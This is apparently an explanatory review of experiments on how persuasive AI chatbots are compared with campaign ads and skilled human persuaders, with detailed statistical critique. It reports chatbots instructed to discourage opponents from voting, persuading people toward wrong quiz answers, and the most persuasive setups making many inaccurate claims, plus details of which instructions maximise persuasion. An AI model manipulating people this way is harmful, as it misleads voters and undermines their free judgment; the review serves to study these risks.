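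The result is more relevant to political fundraising than to persuasion. Jiang and colleagues studied ads that ask for an immediate action, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a donation. Nearly half the presidential ads that Allcott and colleagues recorded on Facebook in 2020 asked for money. A click on one of those ads is a step towards a donation, but a click on an ad meant to change someone's mind may only mean that a supporter liked it.

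Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did involve human writers. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) sampled 2,000 ads made by pairs of people or by a person working with an AI, and compared them five at a time in 400 small campaigns. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) tested whether the AI's assigned personality made a difference, using more than 1,100 ads made by people and AIs working together. Both experiments measured how the ads performed, but neither held delivery constant, so both papers rightly describe their estimates as conditional on the platform's algorithm.

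### What if AI only makes ads cheaper?

Even if AI wrote no better than people, it could help a campaign by making ads cheaper to produce, which would leave money to test more of them. In the simulation by Hewitt and colleagues, a campaign with a $5 million media budget spends about $550,000 producing and testing 20 ads, including $300,000 on production. If AI made production free, the same $550,000 would pay for testing 44 ads.

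If the ads' effects follow a bell curve with the spread the simulation assumes, a perfect test of 20 ads would typically find one that is 93% more persuasive than the average ad. A perfect test of 44 would find one that is about 110% more persuasive, so testing the extra 24 ads would make the ad the campaign finally runs only about 9% more persuasive. Testing still costs money, and the more ads a campaign has tried, the less likely the next one is to beat them all.

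A smaller campaign would gain more. With $55,000, it could make and test two ads in the same way, or test four if production were free. The best of four is typically about 18% more persuasive than the best of two.

These figures assume that AI produces ads as good and as varied as those campaigns make now. That assumption is reasonable for short texts. The effects of the messages in the 24-model experiment varied by about 60% of their average, slightly more than those of the campaign ads. But much of the production cost goes on making a video, and the political experiments described here tested AI's writing, not its videos.

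## Do AI conversations persuade more than campaign ads in the same experiment?

Researchers who tested chatbots against real campaign ads in early 2025 found the two about equally persuasive. When some of the same researchers repeated the comparison that August with newer models, AI did better than the ad, but they compared the two directly on only one issue, immigration. The better-known claim that a chatbot is about four times as persuasive as an ad comes from comparing results from separate studies.

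### Chatbots before three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and explained it in writing. A chatbot that could read the explanation then argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. After about six minutes of conversation, participants rated their preference again.

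The table shows how far apart the chatbots for opposing candidates left people, after allowing for their initial preferences.

| Election | Participants | Gap on the 0–100 scale (95% interval) | Gap in stated vote, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 8.4 for Mark Carney, 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre |
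| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki |

Facts seem to account for much of the chatbots' persuasive effect. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap on the 0–100 scale shrank to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

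### Where "four times as persuasive" comes from

The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe this as roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points, according to The Good Men Project. Both chatbot figures cover only people who started on the other side, while the ad averages include viewers who already supported the candidate and had less room to move.

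The 2.9-point gap covers everyone, but it compares two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, whereas ad studies compare an ad with a placebo. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap. On stated vote, that is 1.5 points for Harris and 1.1 for Trump. A single forced viewing of a presidential ad moved votes by 0.7 points in the 2016 surveys and 0.8 in 2020. By this rough calculation, a conversation was a little less than twice as persuasive as an ad.

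Some of that change may have come from mobilisation. The researchers had told the chatbots to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points, while opponents' did not detectably change.

Even a careful version of this comparison uses a baseline from different people, who saw ads for different candidates in different years. Participants in 2024 may have been easier or harder to persuade than those in 2016, whatever the method. The baseline is also American, so it helps little in interpreting the larger effects in Canada and Poland. The chatbots may have argued better there, or the voters may have been more open to persuasion by anyone. Showing an ad to some voters in the same experiments would have helped to separate these explanations.

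Lin and colleagues' experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics had a control group. A chatbot arguing for the measure raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, and one arguing against it lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points. The researchers' benchmark for video ads on policy issues was about 4.5 points, according to Brewminate, but that figure also comes from outside the experiment. Few voters are likely to have had well-rehearsed opinions on psychedelics.

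In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee asked for a more cautious claim about beating ads. The referee argued that the effects would be similar to those of earlier human-made messages after correcting for the number of statistical tests. That is a poor reason for caution, because the correction changes how confident researchers should be that an effect exists, not the size of the effect. A much better reason is that the baseline for ads came from other studies.

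### The same shift on three scales

Another referee pointed out that a person who moves from 100 to 98 on a 0–100 scale has barely changed their view. The average shift doesn't measure how many people changed sides.

Suppose ten people rate a policy at 0, 10, 20, 30, 45, 45, 60, 80, 90 and 100, and everyone above 50 counts as a supporter. Message A raises the three lowest ratings by 10 points each. Message B raises the two ratings of 45 by 15 points each.

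| | Shift in average rating | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in share of supporters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message A | 3 points | 0.09 | 0 percentage points |
| Message B | 3 points | 0.09 | 20 percentage points |

Each message adds a total of 30 points across ten people, so the average rating rises by 3. The standard deviation of the original ratings is about 32, so both messages have an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. But Message A adds no supporters, while Message B raises support from 40% to 60%.

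The size of an effect in standard deviations also depends on how much the audience already disagrees. American voters were so divided over Harris and Trump that the standard deviation in Lin and colleagues' experiment was roughly 41 points, which makes the 2.9-point gap about 0.07 standard deviations. If the standard deviation had been 20 points, the same gap would have been 0.14 standard deviations.

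The referees Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu noted that a single scale running from Harris to Trump forces people to weigh the candidates against each other. A move towards Trump could mean that a person likes Trump more or Harris less, and the forced contrast might exaggerate the effect. In the 2016 ad surveys, people rated candidates separately, so those ratings are not directly comparable with these.

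Many other studies use a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One step is a quarter of the range, so a shift of 0.4 steps equals 10 points on a 0–100 scale. No similar rule converts a shift in the average into a change in the share of supporters, because that change depends on how many people were close to the line between supporting and not supporting.

### Conversation against a written message

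The largest study of AI persuasion compared conversations with text written by the same models. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers call these shifts percentage points, but they are changes in the average rating, not in the share of supporters.

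Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the GPT-4o messages moved opinion by 6.1 points and the GPT-4.5 messages by 6.9. Conversations moved opinion a further 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5, so they were about 50% more persuasive than the messages. (The article's figure for GPT-4o is 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.) A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

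Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage for conversation, although their experiments should have been able to detect a 3-point difference. This may be because their conversations made much the same arguments as their single messages. In the British experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A nine-minute conversation has room for many more claims than a 200-word message, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information rather than the exchange itself. Comparing the conversation with a longer text that made the same claims would have tested this.

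Personalisation contributed little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods:

- giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons
- training it on conversations that included personal data
- choosing among its draft replies with a second model that also used the data

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. This estimate is precise enough to show a real benefit, unlike those from smaller studies of tailoring, but the benefit is only about a twentieth of the total effect.

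Other changes made more difference. The effect was 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but about 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. A campaign can't check every conversation in advance, as it can with an ad.

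None of the experiments included a campaign ad. The written messages were also first attempts that nobody had tested against alternatives, so they were a weaker comparison than the ad a well-funded campaign would choose.

### AI against real campaign videos

Chen and colleagues tested AI against human-made videos in two experiments with 10,417 people, whom they recruited through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in studies. In the first, in December 2024, participants did one of the following:

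- watched an unrelated video
- watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents
- chatted about this policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, which identified itself as an AI
- had a similar chat with Claude posing as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso

The teacher's video was a demanding comparison because the researchers chose it for its large effect in earlier work. It raised the share of people who supported the policy by 15.7 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 15.5. Five weeks later, the effects were 7.0 points for the video and 6.9 for the chatbots. Whether Claude admitted to being an AI made no detectable difference.

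Few campaign ads last three minutes, so the second experiment, in March 2025, used real ads of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ads and chatbots argued for the lower fees, for letting transgender people use the restroom that matches their gender, and against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. On average across the three issues, the ads and chatbots differed by 0.1 percentage points in the share of people they persuaded, with a standard error of 1.0. (The paper prints the difference as 0.001 percentage points, but the figure is a proportion.)

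On the full five-point scale, the ads' effect was 0.06 steps larger than the chatbot's, or 1.5 points out of 100, a statistically significant difference. It came mostly from the restroom issue, where the ad had an effect of 0.35 steps and the chatbot 0.21. The result is therefore either a tie or a small advantage for the ads, depending on the scale. The researchers asked for opinions only once in this experiment, so the five-week result applies to the teacher's video, not to ordinary campaign ads.

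### Newer models against the same ad

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with 12,988 people in August 2025. They kept two of the issues, college fees and the minimum wage. For each issue, they randomly assigned people in the AI group to GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Grok 4 from xAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google or Claude Sonnet 4.

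The models received either a plain instruction to persuade or the fact-based instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. This time the fact-based instruction had no overall advantage. On college fees, the effect was 19.6 percentage points with the fact-based instruction and 21.0 with the plain one. The fact-based instruction made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive, so a campaign can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

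The college-fees ad was the same 43-second video as in March. It raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average, ranging from 18.8 for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude. The chatbots' average lead of 6.8 points is far too large to be due to chance. On the five-point scale, the lead was 0.15 steps, or about 4 points out of 100.

About 1.6% of people in the AI groups dropped out before giving their opinions, compared with 0.4% in the ad group. If the most hostile people were the ones who left, the AI would look more persuasive than it was, but too few left to explain the gap in persuasion between the AI and the ad.

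### Was it the AI that improved?

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that gains in general capability have made language models substantially more persuasive. Comparing their results with the March experiment suggests that these gains explain only part of the increase.

| Issue and outcome | Ad, March 2025 | AI, March 2025 | Ad, August 2025 | AI, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College fees, share persuaded (percentage points) | 19.1 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 20.3 |
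| College fees, five-point scale (steps) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Minimum wage, share persuaded (percentage points) | 9.7 | 12.5 | 5.9 (reweighted from March) | 13.6 |
| Minimum wage, five-point scale (steps) | 0.40 | 0.43 | No result | 0.52 |

On college fees, the chatbots persuaded exactly the same share of people in both experiments. AI did better than the ad in the second only because the ad's effect fell by 5.6 points. On the five-point scale, AI's effect rose by about as much as the ad's fell, so each change accounted for roughly half of the turnaround.

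The chatbots still outperformed the ad in August, when both faced the same kind of audience. If the August participants were harder to persuade in general, matching the earlier result was itself an improvement. But the change since March is less certain than the August lead. AI's advantage on college fees grew by about 5 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.5, so chance could account for a good part of the increase.

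The ad's decline also shows why it is risky to take a baseline from another experiment. The ad's measured effect fell by more than 5 points between two experiments run five months apart, even though both used the same video, question and recruitment company. Comparisons across countries, years and outcome scales therefore deserve very little weight.

The instructions also changed between the experiments. Claude's March prompt drew on training materials for canvassers and included instructions to use simple language, show compassion, name people's emotions and keep each reply under about 60 words. In August, the models had either the plain or the fact-based instructions. The typical conversation then contained 614 words from the chatbot, compared with 281 in March.

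Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions based on deep canvassing made models less persuasive than a plain request to persuade, so the March prompt may have made Claude 3.7 less persuasive. If so, some of the apparent progress came from better instructions or longer replies, and the older model might have beaten the ad with the same changes. Nobody tested Claude 3.7 with the new instructions in August, so the experiments can't show how much of the progress came from the newer model.

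### The missing minimum-wage ad

Because of a technical fault, participants assigned to the minimum wage ad saw a blank page instead. Chen, Kalla and Le moved them into the control group and used the ad's effect from the March experiment, where it had increased opposition to the $15 minimum wage by 9.7 percentage points.

The August participants differed somewhat from those in March. For example, 62% were women, compared with 57% in March, and they were more supportive of lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. The researchers therefore reweighted the March results, counting some people more than others, to match the August sample on ten characteristics. To match the share of women alone, they would count each woman in the March sample as 62/57 = 1.09 people and each man as 38/43 = 0.88.

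Reweighting lowered the ad's effect by 3.8 points to 5.9, which gave AI, at 13.6, a lead of 7.7. The reduction is surprisingly large for samples that differed only modestly. If the ad had moved women by 4 points and men by 14, for example, its average effect would have been 8.3 points in the March sample and 7.8 after reweighting by sex, a fall of half a point. A fall of 3.8 points would require the ad to work very differently on groups whose shares of the sample had changed.

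Oddly, the standard error also fell by half after reweighting, from 1.6 points to 0.8, even though the data came from the same 1,509 people. Reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise because it relies more heavily on some people than on others, so the true margin of error is probably wider than reported.

Without the reweighting, AI's lead would be 3.9 points. In March, when both methods were tested on the same audience, the chatbot's estimated lead on this issue was 2.6 points, with a standard error of 1.7. So AI probably has some advantage over this ad, but the 7.7-point estimate is doubtful. Reweighting adjusts only for characteristics the researchers measured, and it can't account for events between March and August.

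### Three models that never faced an ad

In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and more recent models. Each chatbot argued against the view the participant already held. Averaged across issues and sides, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the positions of a net 18.7% of participants, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%.

The experiment included a placebo video but no campaign ad. The researchers left the ad out because earlier models had already outperformed it and they considered the existing estimates of its effect reliable. They conclude that all seven models they tested outperform campaign ads, but they never tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 in the same experiment as an ad.

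The November effects also depended heavily on which side the AI took. Claude raised support for the lower college fees by 31.4 percentage points among opponents, but reduced it by only 7.1 points among supporters. A fair comparison would need an ad that argues the same side to the same kind of people.

The closest available comparison uses March participants who initially disagreed with the ad they saw. The college-fees ad persuaded a net 14.9% of them, while the November chatbots persuaded between 19.1% and 31.4% of opponents. On the minimum wage, the ad persuaded 10.1% and the chatbots between 10.2% and 16.2%. Grok 4 was the least persuasive chatbot on both issues. Claude's lead over the ad on college fees is large enough to be convincing even though the ad figure comes from March. Grok's leads are too small to be convincing, because the ad's effect changed by more than 5 points between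 March and August.

### Minutes against seconds

The ads lasted between 30 and 60 seconds, while participants could chat with the AI for up to 500 seconds before the survey moved them on. The experiments therefore compare one ad with one conversation, without equalizing the time voters spend on each.

A longer video isn't necessarily more persuasive. The three-minute teacher's video raised support for the lower college fees by 15.7 percentage points in December 2024, less than the 43-second ad did the following March. The comparison is rough because these were separate experiments, but it suggests that the AI's lead in August was not only due to the extra time it took. The conversation also kept people's attention, which a long video might not have done.

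But a campaign with several minutes of someone's attention would be unlikely to show only the same short ad. It could show several ads or a longer film, or let the person read a detailed argument. The newer models were more persuasive than one short ad on college fees, but they have not been compared with any of these alternatives, which might also have persuaded a voter willing to spend eight minutes on politics more than the short ad did.

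## Do AI conversations persuade more than skilled human persuaders?

In live text chats, recent language models have changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The main evidence is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI shifted opinions 5.9 points more than the canvassers did on a 100-point scale of agreement, and it raised more than three times as much for charity. But the canvassers had to type, and they normally talk to people face to face.

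An earlier experiment showed that AI could persuade better than ordinary people with money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid some participants for correct quiz answers and others for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers gave the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader and 59.9% when a person was. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones. Claude's influence weakened over the ten questions, while the humans' did not. Quiz takers are easy to persuade, though, because someone who doesn't know the answer has little reason to resist advice.

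### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on political opinions and used much better human persuaders. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, British adults rated their agreement with one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software then randomly paired each person with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chatbot that discussed something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants then rated the policy again.

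The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in their earlier British experiments.

The researchers also worked unusually hard to find and motivate good human persuaders. They started with 132 ordinary Prolific workers. They then held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. Next they recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies and did about eight hours of paid research. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the ordinary workers, the best performer won £1,000.

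AI moved the average rating by 12.9 points compared with the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Prolific workers | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Champion debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Champion debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
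| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The row for coached debaters compares them with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average across all three experiments. AI's lead over ordinary workers was nearly twice its lead over the debaters, so a study that recruits only ordinary workers will overestimate how much AI adds to a professional campaign.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started out opposed. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th.

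The researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, in case a few were much better than the average. The best, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI. The researchers adjusted each estimate towards the group's average, because most persuaders held fewer than 30 conversations and an extreme score is usually partly due to luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone could produce. With so few conversations per persuader, the experiments could still have missed someone slightly better than the AI.

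### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Forty-three debaters came back for a second experiment after two four-hour training sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After the training, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the training may not have helped.

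Slowing the AI and shortening its replies made much more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore created a restricted version that waited about as long as a debater and wrote about as much.

Matching the length took some care, because models follow word limits only loosely. Each day, the researchers set a new target using this formula:

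**target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)**

*E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters averaged 54 words and the model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the next target would be (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words, which would bring the model's final average to 54.

The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one. The test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more, but it is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write in the time available.

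Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text helped because it contained more facts. Using software, they counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the restricted AI. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers detected no further advantage from being an AI. Participants also rated the restricted AI 11.8 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and for feeling understood.

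The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have persuaded people more. The researchers also never varied the number of claims separately from the amount of text. Checkable claims may still be false, and although some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, others were far less accurate.

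### What kind of baseline is a typing canvasser?

A campaign that pays people to text with voters should look at the results for the unrestricted AI, since it would have no reason to slow its own chatbot down. AI's 5.9-point lead over canvassers is a much poorer guide for a campaign that sends people door to door.

The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster than that. Reading one of the AI's 294-word replies aloud would take about two minutes, and few voters would listen that long without interrupting. Moving from text to speech would therefore speed up the humans and force the AI to give shorter replies. The AI's lead would probably shrink, as it did when the researchers restricted the AI in text.

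The chat platform also restricted the human persuaders in other ways. To keep AI-generated text out of their messages, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and prevented persuaders from typing until their partner had replied. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers. A campaign's texting team could keep a file of its best arguments, which might give it some of the AI's speed.

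The canvassers' experience didn't match the task especially well either. They came from a fundraising firm, so they were used to asking for donations rather than arguing about pensions or the monarchy. They received the list of policies a week in advance but weren't paid for time to prepare. They were less persuasive than the debaters, despite earning more than four times as much per hour. AI's lead over people who regularly canvass on political issues could be smaller.

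There are also reasons to doubt that meeting in person would let human persuaders match AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that political messages are only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In the video experiment by Santoro and colleagues, skilled listening did not make canvassers more persuasive. AI can also hold spoken conversations. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI callers discussed government spending with about 4,300 Americans. The callers' apparent gender had no meaningful effect on persuasion, but the experiment did not compare AI callers with human ones.

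All participants in the British experiments were paid to chat with a stranger. Real canvassing gains only about half a point per conversation shortly before a general election. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it, and the persuaders in these experiments already had participants' attention. A volunteer may also know the person at the door, and AI's lead over strangers might not extend to people the voter already trusts.

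### Asking for money

The fourth experiment suited the canvassers better. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a chatbot that discussed something non-political, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation achieves.

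Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, compared with 6.6 points for the canvassers. These revised figures make Claude more than three times as effective. Some accounts describe AI as nearly three times as effective because the first version of the paper, in June 2026, gave 17.2 and 6.4 points.

This is a stronger result than a change in a rating, because people gave away real money and the canvassers were working for a cause they knew. However, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may have little to do with ordinary donations. The firm's record supports this objection, since its 22,583 donors had given £824,297, an average of £36.50 each, which is more than 36 times the most anyone could give in the experiment. Participants had also only just received the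 bonus, and giving away a windfall is easier than signing up to a monthly payment. The canvassers' skill may lie in getting people to make that larger commitment, which the experiment did not test.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants back. The median time since taking part was 10 months for people from the first two experiments and 5 months for those from the canvassing experiment on policies.

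| | Effect straight after the chat, in points | Effect at the follow-up, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 |

About 15% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect. The difference between those shares means little, because both remaining effects are small and a point either way would completely change the comparison. The decline is much clearer. A month after the earlier British experiments, people had kept 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, so much of the remaining change seems to disappear after the first month. The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance.

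A campaign chat in January would have little effect left by a November election, even if the AI had at first been far more persuasive than a canvasser. A chat in the last week before the election might keep much more of its effect, but these experiments did not measure opinions a few days later.

The participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. Those who had talked to Claude or a canvasser no longer gave detectably more than the control group. A fading effect matters less to a charity than to a candidate, since the charity has already received the first donation. But the result suggests that the conversation prompted a single gift without making people more generous towards the cause in the long term.

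### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes rather than actions such as donating or voting. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether effects on attitudes predict effects on actions. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults had conversations averaging seven minutes with models such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models tried to get them to sign a real petition on subjects including nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

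Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised donations to the organisation by about 8p per person. Participants could earn more money for the organisation by clicking repeatedly on the screen, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

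Neither experiment included a human persuader or a static message, so the 19.7 points are an effect relative to no persuasion, not an uplift over either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effects match or exceed many from earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing. But those experiments involved different causes and different people, so the comparison is as unreliable as the one behind the claim that a chatbot is four times as persuasive as an ad.

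More importantly, in the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, the combinations that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting people to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

These correlations rest on only 15 and 8 points of comparison, so they don't rule out a moderate relationship. A standard calculation gives intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.8, respectively. The comparison between particular strategies is stronger evidence.

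- Giving people facts about the issue was the most effective of the eight strategies at changing attitudes but the least effective at producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 percentage points.
- Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points.
- Letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies gained 23.7 points.

How much people said they had learned also predicted how far their attitudes moved but not whether they signed.

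One explanation is that the AI persuaded some people and mobilised others. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already opposes facial recognition needs a reason to act now, and another statistic about its dangers may not provide one. The researchers found this difference between the two groups in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

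A study that measures only attitudes is therefore a poor basis for choosing how to recruit volunteers, raise money or get supporters to the polls. The fact-heavy instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues used against the debaters would have been the worst of the eight choices for a petition drive. Even if AI beats canvassers at changing attitudes, it may not beat them at getting people to act. In the donation experiment, AI was also better at getting people to act, but with different instructions and by a different margin.

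Attitudes are probably a better guide to how people vote than to whether they vote. A person who always votes doesn't need a push to act, and will vote differently if their preference changes enough. Nobody has tested this for AI with real votes. Signing a petition also takes little effort and happens moments after the chat, while voting may come weeks later.

### Why older studies found a tie

Before these experiments, the research as a whole suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments and found no overall difference, but their AI "communicators" included virtual assistants and robot journalists. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at language models and found seven studies published by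 May 2025, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates of how AI compared with people.

They expressed each estimate as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the AI and human effects divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.02 in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, that average would equal a lead of 0.6 points, and the 5.9-point lead over canvassers would equal a *g* of about 0.2.

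The average combines very different comparisons. In seven of the estimates, people read a single text by an AI or a human. In two more, from Chen and colleagues, the AI held a conversation but the human message was a video. In the remaining three, participants chatted live with either an AI or a person. One of these comes from Liu and colleagues and two from the GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues. AI was more persuasive in all three, although one of the differences could have been due to chance. Results varied between studies far more than random error would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one use of AI.

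Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the newest studies find AI ahead because they use frontier models in live conversation. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis supports it only weakly. Hölbling and colleagues found an advantage for conversations when they analysed format, model and subject together, but they estimated six quantities from 12 results and warn that the analysis may have fitted noise. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. GPT-4 was the only type of model in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single texts were about health. The analysis therefore had little chance of separating the effect of conversation from those of the model and the subject.

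The experiment with the slowed AI provides better evidence. Most of the single texts in the meta-analysis were under 200 words, so the AI couldn't use its ability to write far more than a person in the same time. When Hackenburg and colleagues took that advantage away from much newer models, those models also only matched skilled humans. The older studies could therefore have found ties, and the newer ones an AI lead, even if the models' reasoning and writing had barely improved.

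Better models may well have contributed too. In *This House Debates AI*, the older Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters and ranked sixth of the 21 on average score. More recent models clearly beat the champions Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. But raters in the Llama debates judged who argued better, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether participants changed their own opinions, so the improvement can't all be credited to the models.

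## What happens when people are free to ignore the AI?

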